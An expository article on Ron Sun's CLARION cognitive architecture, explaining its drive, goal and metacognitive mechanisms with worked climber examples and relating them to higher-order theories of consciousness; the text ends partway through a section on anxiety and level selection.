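# Drives, Metacognition and Conscious Affect in the CLARION Cognitive Architecture

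## What CLARION is and what higher-order theories of consciousness claim

CLARION is a computational model of the human mind. Ron Sun, a cognitive scientist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, has been developing it with his research group since the 1990s. The name stands for Connectionist Learning with Adaptive Rule Induction On-line, though Sun writes it as an ordinary word, Clarion, in his recent papers. The model covers action, reasoning, memory, learning, motivation and metacognition (the monitoring and adjustment of one's own thinking) together, whereas many computer models in psychology cover a single ability, such as recalling a list of words.

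Cognitive scientists call a model of this breadth a cognitive architecture. *Enhancing Computational Cognitive Architectures with LLMs* (Sun, 2025) defines it as a general-purpose computational theory of the mind that combines different psychological functions, and often different computing methods, in one framework. (LLMs are large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT.) Because the theory is written as a program, researchers can give it a task that people have done in the laboratory and compare its behaviour with theirs. To get the program to run, they also have to specify details that a theory in ordinary prose can leave open, such as what exactly anxiety changes in a person's thinking, although they may have to guess.

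According to *Xapagy* (2011), which presents a different architecture and compares it with CLARION, Sun's stated goal was to capture three interactions that other architectures handled inadequately: between implicit and explicit processes, between cognition and metacognition, and between cognition and motivation. The CLARION project, which the US Office of Naval Research helps fund, also aims to build artificial agents for certain tasks, but its ultimate goal is a unified explanation of a wide range of cognitive phenomena.

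### Four subsystems on two levels

CLARION has four subsystems:

- The action-centred subsystem (ACS) chooses what to do, whether that is a movement in the world or an internal step such as starting to reason about a problem.
- The non-action-centred subsystem (NACS) stores facts and reasons with them, usually under the direction of the ACS.
- The motivational subsystem (MS) holds the agent's basic needs, which Sun calls drives, and the goals that serve them.
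- The metacognitive subsystem (MCS) monitors the other three and regulates them, for example by choosing the current goal.

A hungry agent shows how these subsystems work together. A lack of food and signs of food nearby strengthen the hunger drive in the MS. The MCS then selects a goal, in this case finding food, based on the strengths of the drives. Both steps follow formulas. The ACS picks actions that suit the goal and the surroundings, and it may direct the NACS to work out where food is likely to be. After the agent eats, the MCS estimates how far the result satisfies the active drives, and the ACS uses that estimate as a reward for learning.

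Each subsystem has two levels. Sun's *Can A Cognitive Architecture Fundamentally Enhance LLMs?* (2024) describes the top level's explicit processes as "roughly, conscious, deliberative" and the bottom level's implicit processes as "roughly, unconscious, intuitive". A learner driver who recites the order of mirror, signal and manoeuvre is using explicit processes. Most cyclists keep their balance implicitly and would struggle to say how. The division comes from dual-process theories in psychology, which Daniel Kahneman popularised using the names System 1 and System 2.

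CLARION's top level represents knowledge with symbols and rules that connect them, while its bottom level uses neural networks. In these networks, knowledge is spread across many numerical connection weights, and no single weight stands for any one fact. In the model, implicit knowledge should be hard to report because the network contains no sentence or rule for the agent to read off.

Chunks connect the top and bottom levels in CLARION. A chunk is a symbol at the top level that stands for a concept and links to the concept's features at the bottom level, which Sun calls microfeatures. The chunk for "apple" might connect to nodes for round, red and edible. When the agent sees an apple, these nodes become active and pass activation up to the chunk. Activation can also pass down, so a rule that mentions apples activates their features. Because apples and plums share features, activating one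 chunk partly activates the other, which lets the agent reason from similarity where it has no rule.

The split between levels is separate from the split between know-how and factual knowledge. The ACS has explicit action rules as well as implicit skills, and the NACS has implicit associations as well as explicit facts. In the MS, drives are at the bottom level and goals are at the top. So a CLARION agent may be strongly hungry, in the sense that a hunger drive is shaping its actions, while the only symbol at the top level of its MS is "find food".

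### How the ACS chooses and learns

Each cycle of the ACS begins with an input state, which consists of sensory input, the current goal and the contents of working memory. A neural network at the bottom level uses this state to compute a value for every possible action at once. The value of action $a$ in state $x$, written $Q(x,a)$, is a measure of how desirable that action is in that state. Because the state includes the goal, walking towards a kitchen may have a high value when the goal is to find food and a low one when the goal is to sleep.

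The bottom level does not simply take the action with the highest value. It draws one at random, with odds that favour the better ones:

$$p(a\mid x)=\frac{e^{Q(x,a)/\tau}}{\sum_i e^{Q(x,a_i)/\tau}}$$

Here $p(a\mid x)$ is the probability of choosing action $a$ in state $x$, the sum runs over all possible actions, and $\tau$, the "temperature", sets the amount of randomness. Suppose there are two actions with values 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1, the agent takes the better action about 73% of the time. At 0.2 it does so about 99% of the time, and at 5 only about 55%. Some randomness helps an agent that learns by trial and error, because otherwise it would never find out that it had underrated an action.

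Meanwhile, the top level looks for rules whose conditions match the situation and selects one of the actions they recommend, again partly at random. The ACS then has up to two proposals. In the simplest scheme, it picks one level's proposal at random, with probabilities that depend on how well each level has been performing. A practised agent may therefore act on habit at one moment and on a rule at the next, and there is some psychological evidence that people use rules intermittently like this.

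The agent acts, observes the new state and perhaps receives a reward. Both levels can learn from the result. The bottom level may use Q-learning, a standard method of learning from reward, which moves the value of the action just taken (its Q value) towards the reward received plus the highest value of any action available in the new state. Over many repetitions, Q values approximate the total reward the agent can expect from that point on. Since the reward reflects how well the agent satisfies its drives and achieves its goals, a Q value is roughly a forecast of how well an action will serve the agent's needs. CLARION's account of emotion uses this forecast.

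The top level can learn from the bottom level. An algorithm called Rule-Extraction-Refinement turns successful implicit behaviour into an explicit rule such as "in this situation, do that". If the rule keeps working, the algorithm tests whether it can apply the rule more widely by dropping a condition. If the rule fails, the algorithm returns to an earlier, narrower version, or deletes the rule if there isn't one. Sun calls this bottom-up learning, in which the skill comes before the ability to state it. Learning can also run top-down, as when someone practises an instruction until it needs no thought.

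### The evidence for CLARION and its present limits

Sun's group has used CLARION to simulate a range of laboratory tasks. Some mainly involve implicit learning, such as responding faster to a sequence of signals that contains a hidden pattern. Others need explicit thought, such as the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves discs between pegs. Sun claims that CLARION accounts for a wider range of psychological findings than other existing architectures, but *Cognitive algorithms and systems of episodic memory, semantic memory and their learnings* (2026), a review, judges that it has simulated fewer human behaviours than ACT-R, a longer-established architecture. The review also finds the linking of symbols to learned features plausible as an idea but not yet proven to be robust and flexible in practice. Because Sun is assessing his own system, it seems safer to credit CLARION with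 the particular tasks it has simulated than with a general lead over its rivals.

In a September 2025 paper, Sun lists three shortcomings of the current version of CLARION. It has little knowledge, especially implicit knowledge, because the simple three-layer networks at its bottom level cannot hold anything like a person's store of intuition. It cannot communicate in natural language. It also captures only a limited part of the interaction between implicit and explicit processes, including the "inner dialogue" in which a person consciously questions and checks their intuitions. This third shortcoming matters most for emotion, because CLARION places drives at the implicit level, and anyone who notices and names a feeling has to make something from that level explicit.

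Sun proposes to remedy this by putting language models at the bottom level, and Killian and Sun explore that integration in *Rule Extraction from Large Language Models within the Clarion Cognitive Architecture*. Other researchers have taken up the motivational side. *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* (2026) proposes conversational agents with changing needs, and treats CLARION as a close precursor because it combines fast motivational signals with slower symbolic goals.

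### The basic idea of higher-order theories

A man comes home from work, answers his children curtly and shuts the cupboard doors harder than he needs to. At about nine o'clock he notices that he is angry with his manager and has been since lunch. This experience is fairly common, and Tullmann (2020) points out that friends and relatives often recognise a person's emotion before the person does.

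According to higher-order theories of consciousness, his anger became conscious at nine o'clock because he then formed a second mental state about it, with a content something like "I am angry". The anger had been affecting what he did all afternoon. It was a first-order state, meaning a mental state about the world or the body, in this case about the manager. Once he also had the higher-order representation, the anger was conscious, meaning there was something it was like for him to be angry. Philosophers use the term Transitivity Principle for the general claim that a conscious state is one that its subject is in some way aware of being in.

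Higher-order theories also require that he become aware of his anger without conscious inference. Suppose his wife had pointed to the cupboard doors and he had concluded that he must be angry. He would then have had a true belief about his own mental state, but the anger might still have had no feel to it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* gives anger inferred from one's own behaviour as a case that the theories exclude.

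The case for higher-order theories starts from the observation that mental states of the same kind can be conscious or unconscious. Carruthers and Gennaro (2026), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness*, cite David Armstrong's example of a driver who "comes to" after several miles on automatic pilot. He must have been seeing the road, or he would have crashed, yet he was not aware of seeing it. If an unconscious perception can guide a car, then representing the world and acting on it do not seem enough to make a state conscious. Awareness of the state is a natural candidate for what is missing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the short argument William Lycan built on this idea: a conscious state is one whose subject is aware of being in it; to be aware of something is to represent it; therefore a conscious state is one that another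 of the subject's mental states represents. The second step is the most open to challenge, and Lycan later gave it up because he came to think that a person can be aware of a state by attending to it, without representing it.

If a state needs a higher-order representation to be conscious, that representation might seem to need another one above it, and so on in an infinite regress. The usual reply is that the higher-order representation need not itself be conscious. At nine o'clock, the man may be attending entirely to his manager and not notice the representation that makes his anger conscious. That representation becomes conscious only when he introspects by turning to examine his own anger.

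First-order theorists such as Fred Dretske and Michael Tye reject higher-order theories. They hold that a state can be conscious because of what it represents about the world or the body and how it influences belief and action, even if no second state represents it. If they are right, we would learn something about self-knowledge by searching for higher-order representations in CLARION, but little about feeling.

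For anyone who takes higher-order theories seriously, though, CLARION looks like a promising place to search, because the MCS receives information about the agent's own drives and acts on it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a higher-order representation as a "meta-cognitive" state, which is nearly the word Sun chose for his subsystem. If much of the MCS's work were implicit, that wouldn't count against it, because higher-order representations can themselves be unconscious.

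But the shared word may cover two different things. The controller in a car engine receives a temperature reading and adjusts the fuel supply without any concept of temperature. The MCS could likewise use the strength of a fear-related drive to choose a goal without representing the agent as afraid. Explicitness would not settle the matter either. The goal "find food" is explicit, but it is about food, and the higher-order theorist is looking for something closer to "I am hungry". The question is whether the MCS represents the agent's drives and feelings as states that the agent is in, or only responds to their strengths.

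## Drives and goals in the motivational subsystem

The motivational subsystem gives each of the agent's drives, such as hunger or the need for safety, a numerical strength. The metacognitive subsystem uses these strengths to choose a goal, and Sun's account of emotion also starts from them.

### Why CLARION has both drives and goals

A cognitive architecture can work with goals alone, as ACT-R does. ACT-R keeps its current goal in a dedicated store, but O'Reilly, Hazy and colleagues point out in *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* (2014) that it has no specific connection between goals and intrinsic motivations. An ACT-R model can pursue the goal of finding food, but the architecture has no mechanism for making it hungry. In *Motivational Representations within a Computational Cognitive Architecture* (2009), Sun proposed that a model of the whole mind needs implicit drives as well as explicit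 goals, and that the agent generates its goals from its drives in response to its situation.

Part of the argument is practical. According to Wilson, Sun and Lynch's tutorial *The CLARION Cognitive Architecture* (2012), an agent has to attend to its essential needs to survive, and it has to choose its actions by some criterion, which they take to be whatever helps the agent keep going. It also has to stick with an activity long enough to make progress, drop it when something more urgent comes up, and learn. A list of explicit goals could help an agent stay focused, but it wouldn't explain where the goals came from or why one mattered more than another.

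The other part is psychological. Wilson and colleagues cite Clark Hull, Henry Murray and Abraham Maslow, three twentieth-century psychologists of motivation, for the view that people have little access to the process that generates their needs. People may still be aware of the needs themselves. A man walking past a bakery may know that he is hungry, although he cannot observe how the smell of bread and the state of his stomach combined to make him so. Placing drives at the implicit level, as CLARION does, therefore doesn't rule out an agent noticing one, but noticing would take some further step.

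An agent can have many active drives at once but pursues only one goal at a time. Drives are diffuse and mostly built in, whereas goals are specific and the agent can set or drop them as needed. For example, someone at an office party might be hungry, want company and want to impress her manager. The single goal of joining the group by the buffet would serve all three drives.

Hull, who developed a detailed theory of drives, defined a drive as a physiological deficit that the right behaviour reduces, as eating reduces hunger. Wilson and colleagues call this the strict notion and replace it with "internally felt needs of all kinds" that are likely to lead to corresponding behaviour. These needs may have nothing to do with the body, and they may be for an ongoing process, such as being in company, or for an end state, such as having eaten. Acting on them may not reduce them. An hour with an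 interesting book, for example, can leave a reader more curious than before. The broader notion avoids some old disputes about whether all motivation is the reduction of a deficit, but it also rules out much less, because almost any regular tendency in behaviour could count as the result of some need.

### The list of drives

Sun limits that freedom by fixing a list of primary drives, which are largely built in. *Emotion* (Sun, Wilson and Lynch, 2015), the group's main paper on the subject, lists 17. The low-level drives are mostly bodily and the high-level ones mostly social. The paper also sorts them by whether they move the agent towards rewards or away from punishments.

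| | Approach | Avoidance | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low-level** | food, water, reproduction | sleep, avoiding danger, avoiding unpleasant stimuli | |
| **High-level** | nurturance, curiosity, dominance and power, recognition and achievement | honour, conservation | affiliation and belongingness, similance, deference, autonomy, fairness |

In CLARION, similance is the drive to resemble and imitate other people. Conservation is the drive to preserve and organise things, and honour is the drive to live up to a code of conduct. Recognition and achievement is the drive to excel and be seen as accomplished.

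Wilson and colleagues classify a drive by whether satisfying it brings a positive reward of its own, as food does. They group sleep with avoiding danger because, on their view, sleep brings no such reward and a tired agent is mainly escaping something bad. The distinction draws on Jeffrey Gray's theory that the brain has one system that responds to signs of reward and another that responds to signs of punishment and produces anxiety. The 2012 tutorial lists affiliation and fairness as approach drives, but the later paper moves them to "both". Because CLARION links anxiety to the avoidance drives in particular, reclassifying a drive changes which situations should make an agent anxious.

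The list of drives draws mainly on the basic psychological needs that Murray proposed in 1938 and a similar set of basic desires that Steven Reiss proposed in 2004. Sun and colleagues say that their drives are closely related to both sets, and that the earlier justifications also apply to their drives "to a significant extent". Sun's list differs from both, however. For example, it leaves out Murray's needs for play and aggression, which Sun regards as products of more basic drives.

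The main evidence Wilson and colleagues mention is Reiss's finding that the motives are largely uncorrelated, so a person's desire for power poorly predicts their curiosity. This supports treating the drives as separate, but it is weaker support for these 17 in particular, because a similar list could fit the data about as well. Reiss also relied on questionnaires, which are slightly awkward evidence for needs that are supposed to be implicit, though people may know what they generally want without knowing how a drive arises on a given occasion.

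Agents can also acquire secondary drives, which Sun's group calls derived drives. These develop through gradual conditioning or instruction while the agent is satisfying its primary drives, and they change more easily than primary drives do. For example, a child praised for tidy handwriting might come to care about neatness for its own sake. Lynch (2020) proposes a set of fine-grained secondary drives for Mockingbird, a CLARION-based musical agent that improvises alongside a live performer. He describes the project as work in progress, so it illustrates a possible use of derived drives but doesn't show whether the idea works.

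CLARION treats personality mostly as differences in how much weight people give each drive. In *Can A Cognitive Architecture Fundamentally Enhance LLMs?*, Sun claims that modelling with the drives has shown they are essential to explaining behaviour as varied as work performance and moral judgement.

### Calculating the strength of a drive

The MS computes drive strengths with a neural network. Sun and colleagues give the formula that the network's calculation rests on:

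$$ds_d = gain_u \times gain_s \times gain_d \times stimulus_d \times deficit_d + baseline_d$$

Here $ds_d$ is the strength of drive $d$. The other terms are:

- $gain_u$, the universal gain, which scales every drive the agent has.
- $gain_s$, the type gain, which scales all the drives of one type, such as all the avoidance drives.
- $gain_d$, the individual gain for this drive alone.
- $stimulus_d$, which measures how relevant the present situation is to the drive.
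- $deficit_d$, the deficit the agent perceives, which also stands for how readily this individual activates the drive.
- $baseline_d$, the strength the drive has when nothing is stirring it up.

Wilson and colleagues describe the stimulus as an internal evaluation of how the current state bears on the drive. It may draw on sensory information, the contents of working memory, the current goal, and an interpretation that the MCS has already filtered. A remembered or imagined threat could therefore raise the danger drive even when no threat is present.

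The deficit is harder to define. For food it is fairly literal, since the agent has eaten less than it needs, but danger has no obvious equivalent. In an earlier tutorial, *The Motivational and Meta-Cognitive Subsystems*, Wilson, Helie and Sun use the certainty of the danger instead and note that this is mathematically equivalent to a deficit. The 2012 tutorial replaces certainty with sensitivity. This changes the meaning but not the arithmetic, because certainty depends on the situation and sensitivity belongs to the individual. If a modeller explains someone's fear by setting this number high, it could mean that the threat is definite or that the person is timid, depending on which version the modeller is using.

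The MS multiplies the stimulus by the deficit, so a drive becomes strong only when the agent has a need and the situation bears on it. If the MS added the two terms, a well-fed agent at a banquet (food stimulus 0.9, deficit 0) would have the same high hunger drive as a starving agent in a desert (stimulus 0, deficit 0.9). Multiplying them brings both drives down to the baseline. Following Tyrrell's 1993 thesis on how agents select actions, Sun's group wants a drive's strength to be proportional to the deficit and to respond to opportunity, and multiplication gives it both properties. An agent that is a little hungrier than it is thirsty, but is standing beside a stream with no food in sight, will want to drink first.

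For danger, the result seems right. If there is no threat, even a very timid agent should have little need to avoid one. For hunger it is clearly wrong, because a starving person in a desert does not stop wanting food. Both tutorials therefore calculate the food drive differently:

$$ds_{food} = 0.95 \times \max(0.30 \times deficit,\ stimulus \times deficit)$$

The formula takes the larger of the two products, so the stimulus effectively counts as 0.30 whenever its actual value is lower. With a deficit of 0.8 and no food in sight, the strength is 0.95 × 0.24, or about 0.23, which gives the agent in the desert a reason to search. If food appears and raises the stimulus to 0.9, the strength rises to about 0.68.

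The maximum makes no difference when an agent has no deficit, so its food drive stays at zero however good the food looks. This seems doubtful, since people sometimes order dessert after a large meal. A modeller could reply that the deficit includes a person's general inclination towards food, which never falls to zero, but then the deficit would no longer measure a lack of anything. Sun's group also says that people often aim for a moderate level of satisfaction. The formula can represent someone having too little company, for example, but it has no term for having too much. The motivation to seek less company would have to come from a different drive, such as autonomy.

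### A climber on an exposed route

Suppose a climber is halfway up a hard route with a long drop beneath her. Other climbers would admire her for finishing it. To keep the arithmetic simple, all her gains are 1 and all her baselines are 0.1.

The drop is highly relevant to "avoiding danger", so the stimulus is 0.9. She is quite sensitive to danger, so the deficit is 0.8. The drive's strength is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.82. For "recognition and achievement", the stimulus is 0.7 and the deficit is 0.6, so the strength is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.52.

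She therefore has two fairly strong drives at once. The MS keeps their strengths separate, so her fear doesn't make her care less about finishing. If she reaches a broad ledge and the danger stimulus falls to 0.2, her drive to avoid danger drops to 0.26, while her drive for recognition stays at 0.52 and becomes the stronger.

The gains can represent differences between people. A bolder climber might have a type gain of 0.5 for avoidance drives. At the same point on the route, his danger drive would be 0.5 × 0.72 + 0.1 = 0.46, which is below his drive for recognition. But a modeller could also get 0.46 by leaving the gain at 1 and halving his deficit. For food, we can distinguish the two over time, because eating lowers the deficit but doesn't change the gain. Where the deficit represents a lasting sensitivity, we can't tell from the drive's strength alone whether the gain or the deficit was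 responsible.

The choice of gains and baselines has a large effect on the strength of the drives. The 2012 tutorial gives the danger drive a gain of 0.98 and no baseline, and gives recognition a gain of 0.40 and a baseline of 0.10. With those settings, the first climber's drives would come to about 0.71 and 0.27, so the gap between them would widen from 0.30 to 0.44. The tutorial offers these values as examples and cites no data for them. When CLARION reproduces an experiment's results, it therefore matters how many of the gains and baselines the modellers chose with those results in mind.

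### The goal list and the goal stack

The formula does not meet some of Tyrrell's other requirements. An agent should usually continue what it is doing, and should keep eating for a while after its worst hunger has passed, but it should be able to stop when a much more urgent need arises. Wilson and colleagues mention that a drive may have extra persistence factors, but CLARION relies on goals for much of this behavior.

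CLARION keeps its goals on a goal list. Each slot can hold a goal chunk, which consists of a symbol that identifies the goal and, optionally, some parameters, such as which ledge to reach. The order of the list makes no difference. The agent can insert a goal, delete one or leave the list alone, and the goals on it compete to become active. Their chances depend on how recently and how often the agent has set them:

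$$B_i = iB_i + c\sum_{l=1}^{n} t_l^{-k}$$

$B_i$ is the activation of goal $i$ and $iB_i$ is its initial value. $n$ is the number of times the agent has set the goal, $t_l$ is the time since the $l$th setting, and $c$ and $k$ are constants. Each setting adds activation that fades over time.

Suppose the climber set the goal "reach the summit" 100 minutes ago and "get to the ledge" 4 minutes ago. If the initial values are 0, $c$ is 1 and $k$ is 0.5, the summit goal has an activation of 0.1 and the ledge goal has 0.5. CLARION then picks a goal at random, using the same kind of weighted odds that the ACS uses for actions. At a temperature of 0.2, it would pick the ledge about 88% of the time. If she had also reminded herself of the summit 25 minutes ago, the summit goal's activation would be 0.3 and the chance of picking the ledge would fall to about 73%.

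This formula does not include drive strength. Drives can affect the competition by influencing which goals the agent sets and how often it sets them, but a goal new to the list gets the same boost whether the drive behind it is strong or weak.

The older alternative is a goal stack. The agent can add a goal to the top or remove the top one, and only the top goal is active. Stacks suit routines with a fixed order. To make tea, the agent must boil water, and to boil water it must fill the kettle, so it stacks the three goals and completes them from the top down. But if the climber had placed "get to the ledge" on top of "reach the summit", she could not return to the summit goal until she had removed the ledge goal. People switch between unfinished tasks all the time. Wilson and colleagues consider the stack too idealised to model this realistically. They prefer the list, which can still imitate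 a stack when necessary because the newest goal tends to have the highest activation.

### Do CLARION's goals include the outcome they aim for?

O'Reilly and colleagues, whose model of motivation follows brain anatomy more closely, credit CLARION with using intrinsic motives to drive goal selection. But they object that this selection seems to be a version of Hull's drive reduction, in which the agent turns to a new goal once the drive behind the old one has fallen below a threshold. In their model, a goal contains a representation of the outcome the agent wants, so it ends by itself when the agent achieves that outcome. The goal also links this outcome to a plan of action and to perceptual cues that let the agent track its progress.

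The first part of the objection doesn't fit the tutorials well. Sun's group explicitly drops Hull's requirement that behaviour reduce a drive, and the MCS normally selects a goal by weighing the support each goal gets from all the drives, without a threshold.

The second part is stronger. A goal chunk consists of a symbol and optional parameters, and it doesn't have to include a description of success. "Find food" could name an activity as easily as an end state. A module in the MCS does evaluate whether the current state satisfies the goal, but the knowledge of what counts as success is in that module and need not be in the goal.

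When they discuss how people cope with emotion, Sun and colleagues define a goal as "a well-defined target state that is actively pursued". This definition includes the goal's outcome, so the two groups are closer than they first appear. The objection then applies to how CLARION stores goals, not to Sun's theory of what a goal is. A modeller could answer the objection by putting the end state into the parameters.

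The two groups also disagree about whether goals must be explicit. Goals are explicit in CLARION, but O'Reilly and colleagues think that they need not be conscious and that subconscious goals may be much more common. If O'Reilly and colleagues are right, even an active goal would be poor evidence that a person is aware of what they want.

### What a drive strength represents

The climber's 0.82 depends on the drop beneath her and on her sensitivity to danger. If the number represents anything, it represents something like "there is a serious need to avoid danger here". In higher-order theories' terms, this makes the drive a first-order state, because it is about her situation and what she needs in it.

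On those theories, the drive is conscious only if something represents the drive itself, as a state the agent is in. The deficit doesn't represent the drive, although Sun's group calls it "perceived". In this sense, a hungry agent perceives a lack of food, which is a condition of the body and one of the causes of the hunger drive, so it can't also be a representation of that drive. The gains don't represent the drive either, since they change its strength as a volume control changes the loudness of a radio.

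The goals are explicit, and Wilson and colleagues say that they help communicate an agent's motivation to its other subsystems and to other agents. But goals are mostly about the world. If the climber calls down that she is heading for the ledge, she has reported her goal, and her partner still has to guess that she is frightened. A goal such as "calm down" would come closer to reporting her fear, and the format of a goal chunk allows it. However, such a goal would need a concept of fear to refer to, and neither the drive formula nor the goal list supplies one.

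The tutorial defines drives as "internally felt needs". Read literally, "felt" would make every active drive conscious, which would be hard to reconcile with placing drives at the implicit level. It is probably safer to read the word as ordinary usage, since no term in the formula distinguishes a drive the agent feels from an equally strong drive it does not feel.

The network produces a number, which the researchers label "avoiding danger" to describe the model. Sun has said that picking out individual drives is only approximate. If a CLARION agent represents a drive as its own state at all, it must do so in one of the subsystems that receive the drive's strength, and the MCS is the main one.

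## How the metacognitive subsystem monitors and regulates the others

The climber on the exposed route has a danger drive of 0.82 and a recognition drive of 0.52. In CLARION, the metacognitive subsystem (MCS) determines whether she goes up or down.

Sun, Zhang and Mathews (2005), in *Modeling Meta-Cognition in a Cognitive Architecture*, use the psychologist John Flavell's 1976 notion of metacognition, which includes knowledge of one's own cognitive processes as well as monitoring and regulating them. A student monitors her thinking when she notices that a proof isn't working, and regulates it when she switches to another method. Laird, Lebiere and colleagues (2025) call CLARION's approach hierarchical because it adds specialised metacognitive modules "on top" of ordinary cognition.

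The MCS as a whole takes in the current state, the current goal, the drive strengths and the contents of a store called the monitoring buffer. Wilson and colleagues divide it into these modules:

| Module | What it uses | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| **Goal setting** | drive strengths, current state | a new goal |
| **Reinforcement** | sensory information, drive strengths, current goal | the reward the ACS learns from |
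| **Filtering** | sensory information, goal, drive strengths, working memory, performance of the subsystems | a selection of each subsystem's inputs and outputs |
| **Learning and reasoning** | not specified separately | the methods that the ACS and NACS use |
| **Level selection** | current state, goal, drive strengths | the balance between the ACS's two levels |
| **Parameter setting** | not specified separately | numerical settings, such as learning rates |
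| **Monitoring buffer** | information about how the subsystems are working | a record that other modules can use |

### Choosing a goal

The goal module gives every possible goal a strength by adding up the support it gets from each drive:

$$gs_g=\sum_{d=1}^{n} relevance_{d,s\to g}\times ds_d$$

Here $gs_g$ is the strength of goal $g$, $ds_d$ is the strength of drive $d$, and $n$ is the number of drives. The term $relevance_{d,s\to g}$ measures how well goal $g$ would serve drive $d$ in the current situation $s$.

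Suppose the climber has two possible goals, "retreat" and "climb on". Retreating would serve her need to avoid danger very well (relevance 0.9) and do nothing for recognition (0). Climbing on would do little for her safety (0.1) and a lot for recognition (0.9). The goal strengths are:

- Retreat: 0.9 × 0.82 + 0 × 0.52 = 0.738
- Climb on: 0.1 × 0.82 + 0.9 × 0.52 = 0.55

The module then chooses a goal at random, with odds set by a Boltzmann distribution, as is usual in CLARION. At a temperature of 0.1, a climber this frightened, in this position, retreats with a probability of about 0.87 and otherwise carries on.

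Wilson and colleagues call this method "balance of interests", because every drive can add to the scores of several goals. They prefer it to a winner-take-all method, in which the agent adopts whichever goal best serves its strongest drive. The two methods can select different goals. Suppose the climber's friends are waiting at the top, and her drive for company has a strength of 0.4 and a relevance of 0.6 to climbing on. This adds 0.24 to the score for "climb on", raising it to 0.79, above the score for "retreat". Under winner-take-all she would still retreat, because her drive to avoid danger is still the strongest.

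If the module repeated its random choice of goal every few seconds, the agent could keep switching back and forth. The current goal therefore gets a bonus. If the climber is already climbing and the bonus is 0.1, her probability of retreating falls from 0.87 to about 0.71. The bonus also gives CLARION some of the persistence that the drive formula lacks.

The relevance values matter as much as the drives. In their earlier tutorial, Wilson and colleagues define relevance by how well a goal has served a drive in the past, and suggest that the agent could estimate it much as it estimates the success of its explicit rules. The 2012 version also makes relevance depend on the current state, which seems a clear improvement because retreating is a good answer to danger only if the way down is safer than the way up. If the climber were close to the top, climbing on would also get her out of danger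 fairly soon. Raising danger's relevance to "climb on" from 0.1 to 0.5 increases that goal's strength to 0.878 and lowers her probability of retreating to about 0.20. Her fear is as strong as before, but someone watching her could easily take her for a confident climber, and a process inside her with access only to her goal could easily make the same error.

### Turning down a drive

The MCS can also act on the drives themselves by adjusting the gains in the drive formula, including the type gain for avoidance drives. Sun's group treats this as one way of regulating emotion.

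Suppose the MCS lowers the climber's avoidance gain from 1 to 0.5. Her danger drive falls from 0.82 to 0.46. The strength of "retreat" becomes 0.414 and that of "climb on" becomes 0.514, so the probability that she retreats is now about 0.27. She will probably finish the route, even though the drop beneath her and her sensitivity to danger haven't changed.

These numbers are the same as those for the naturally bold climber, whose avoidance gain was 0.5 from the start. In the model, a timid person who has calmed herself can have the same drives and make the same choices as a person who was never very frightened. The difference is that the timid climber's gain has changed and might change back.

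Adjusting a type gain is a fairly imprecise way to regulate drives. CLARION also classes sleep and honour as avoidance drives, so halving this gain would make the climber less afraid, but also less inclined to rest and less concerned about her code of conduct.

### Generating a reward

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, a number that measures how well the agent is doing, and the world does not supply one. When the climber steps down onto the ledge, the only change outside her is her position. Wilson and colleagues regard the source of the reward as the key problem in reinforcement learning, and they have the MCS produce it internally.

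The reinforcement module compares the current state with the current goal, taking the active drives into account. It may output a yes or no, or a graded judgement of how far the state satisfies the goal. The judgement can come from a neural network at the bottom level or from explicit rules at the top level, such as "if the goal is to reach the ledge and both feet are on it, the reward is 1". A climber whose goal was to continue past the ledge would get no reward for reaching it.

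The module only has to reward states that directly satisfy a goal, because Q-learning passes value back to the steps that led there. It multiplies the value of later steps by a discount factor, which determines how much delayed rewards count. Suppose the ledge is three moves away, reaching it earns a reward of 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. With enough practice, the values of the three moves become 0.81, 0.9 and 1, in order. With a discount factor of 0.5, the first move would be worth only 0.25.

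The two tutorials differ on what counts as success. In the earlier one, Wilson and colleagues judge success by how far the state satisfies the goal, with the drives as context. In 2012 they also let the module evaluate whether the state satisfies the drives directly. For example, if the climber reached the ledge and found it was loose rock, she would have achieved her goal, but her need for safety would be as pressing as ever, and it would be odd for her to learn that going there was a good idea.

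However, if the drives count directly and the reinforcement module treats any fall in a drive as a success, the MCS could produce a reward just by turning a drive down. Halving the avoidance gain, for example, would produce a reward while the climber hung from the same hold. A modeller could avoid this by rewarding only changes in a drive that come from the situation or the deficit.

### Filtering information and adjusting the other subsystems

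The filtering modules control what each subsystem receives and which of its outputs get through. They can suppress some dimensions of the input, such as colour or location, and pass on others. They can also pass different information to different subsystems. For example, the ACS might receive details of the handholds within reach while the NACS receives the features of the rock face that help it recall the route.

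Filtering can also alter the drives, because the stimulus in the drive formula may be an interpretation that the MCS has already filtered. Climbers sometimes tell each other not to look down. If suppressing the view lowered the danger stimulus from 0.9 to 0.4, the climber's danger drive would fall to 0.42 and her probability of retreating to about 0.21. Halving the gain has a similar effect, but filtering the view does not change her desire for sleep. Unlike the gain change, however, filtering might make her miss a real change in the danger below.

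Drive strengths are among the filter's inputs, so CLARION has a feedback loop. Fear can influence what the agent attends to, which can in turn strengthen or weaken the fear. Whether the loop calms an agent or makes it panic depends on how the modeller sets up the filter.

Another module selects learning and reasoning methods, which can differ between the ACS and the NACS and between modules within each. One of the NACS's methods combines reasoning from similarity with forward chaining, which applies rules to known facts to reach new conclusions. The ACS can also select the NACS's methods, so the MCS isn't the only subsystem that controls how the agent reasons.

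The parameter module sets parameters such as the learning rate, the discount factor, the temperature of action selection, and the thresholds at which the ACS extracts or revises a rule. It might lower the temperature when a mistake would have serious consequences, so that the climber sticks to the moves she trusts. Wilson and colleagues list the settings that the MCS can change but give no general rule for when it should change them, so the modeller largely has to decide this.

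### How strong drives shift control between the two levels

Instead of basing the odds of using each of the ACS's levels on past performance, the MCS can set them from the strength of the agent's drives. Wilson and colleagues suggest using an inverted-U curve, which goes up and then down as the drives get stronger. They take the shape from the Yerkes–Dodson law, an old generalisation in psychology that people perform best at a moderate level of arousal. The curve has the form

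$$P=ax^2+bx+c$$

where $P$ is the probability of using one of the levels, $x$ is some combination of drive strengths, $a$ is negative, and $c$ is between 0 and 1. In the 2012 version, $x$ may be the strength of the strongest avoidance drive.

For a simulation of how anxiety affects stereotyped errors, Wilson and colleagues used

$$P_{TL}=-0.38x^2+0.20x+0.58$$

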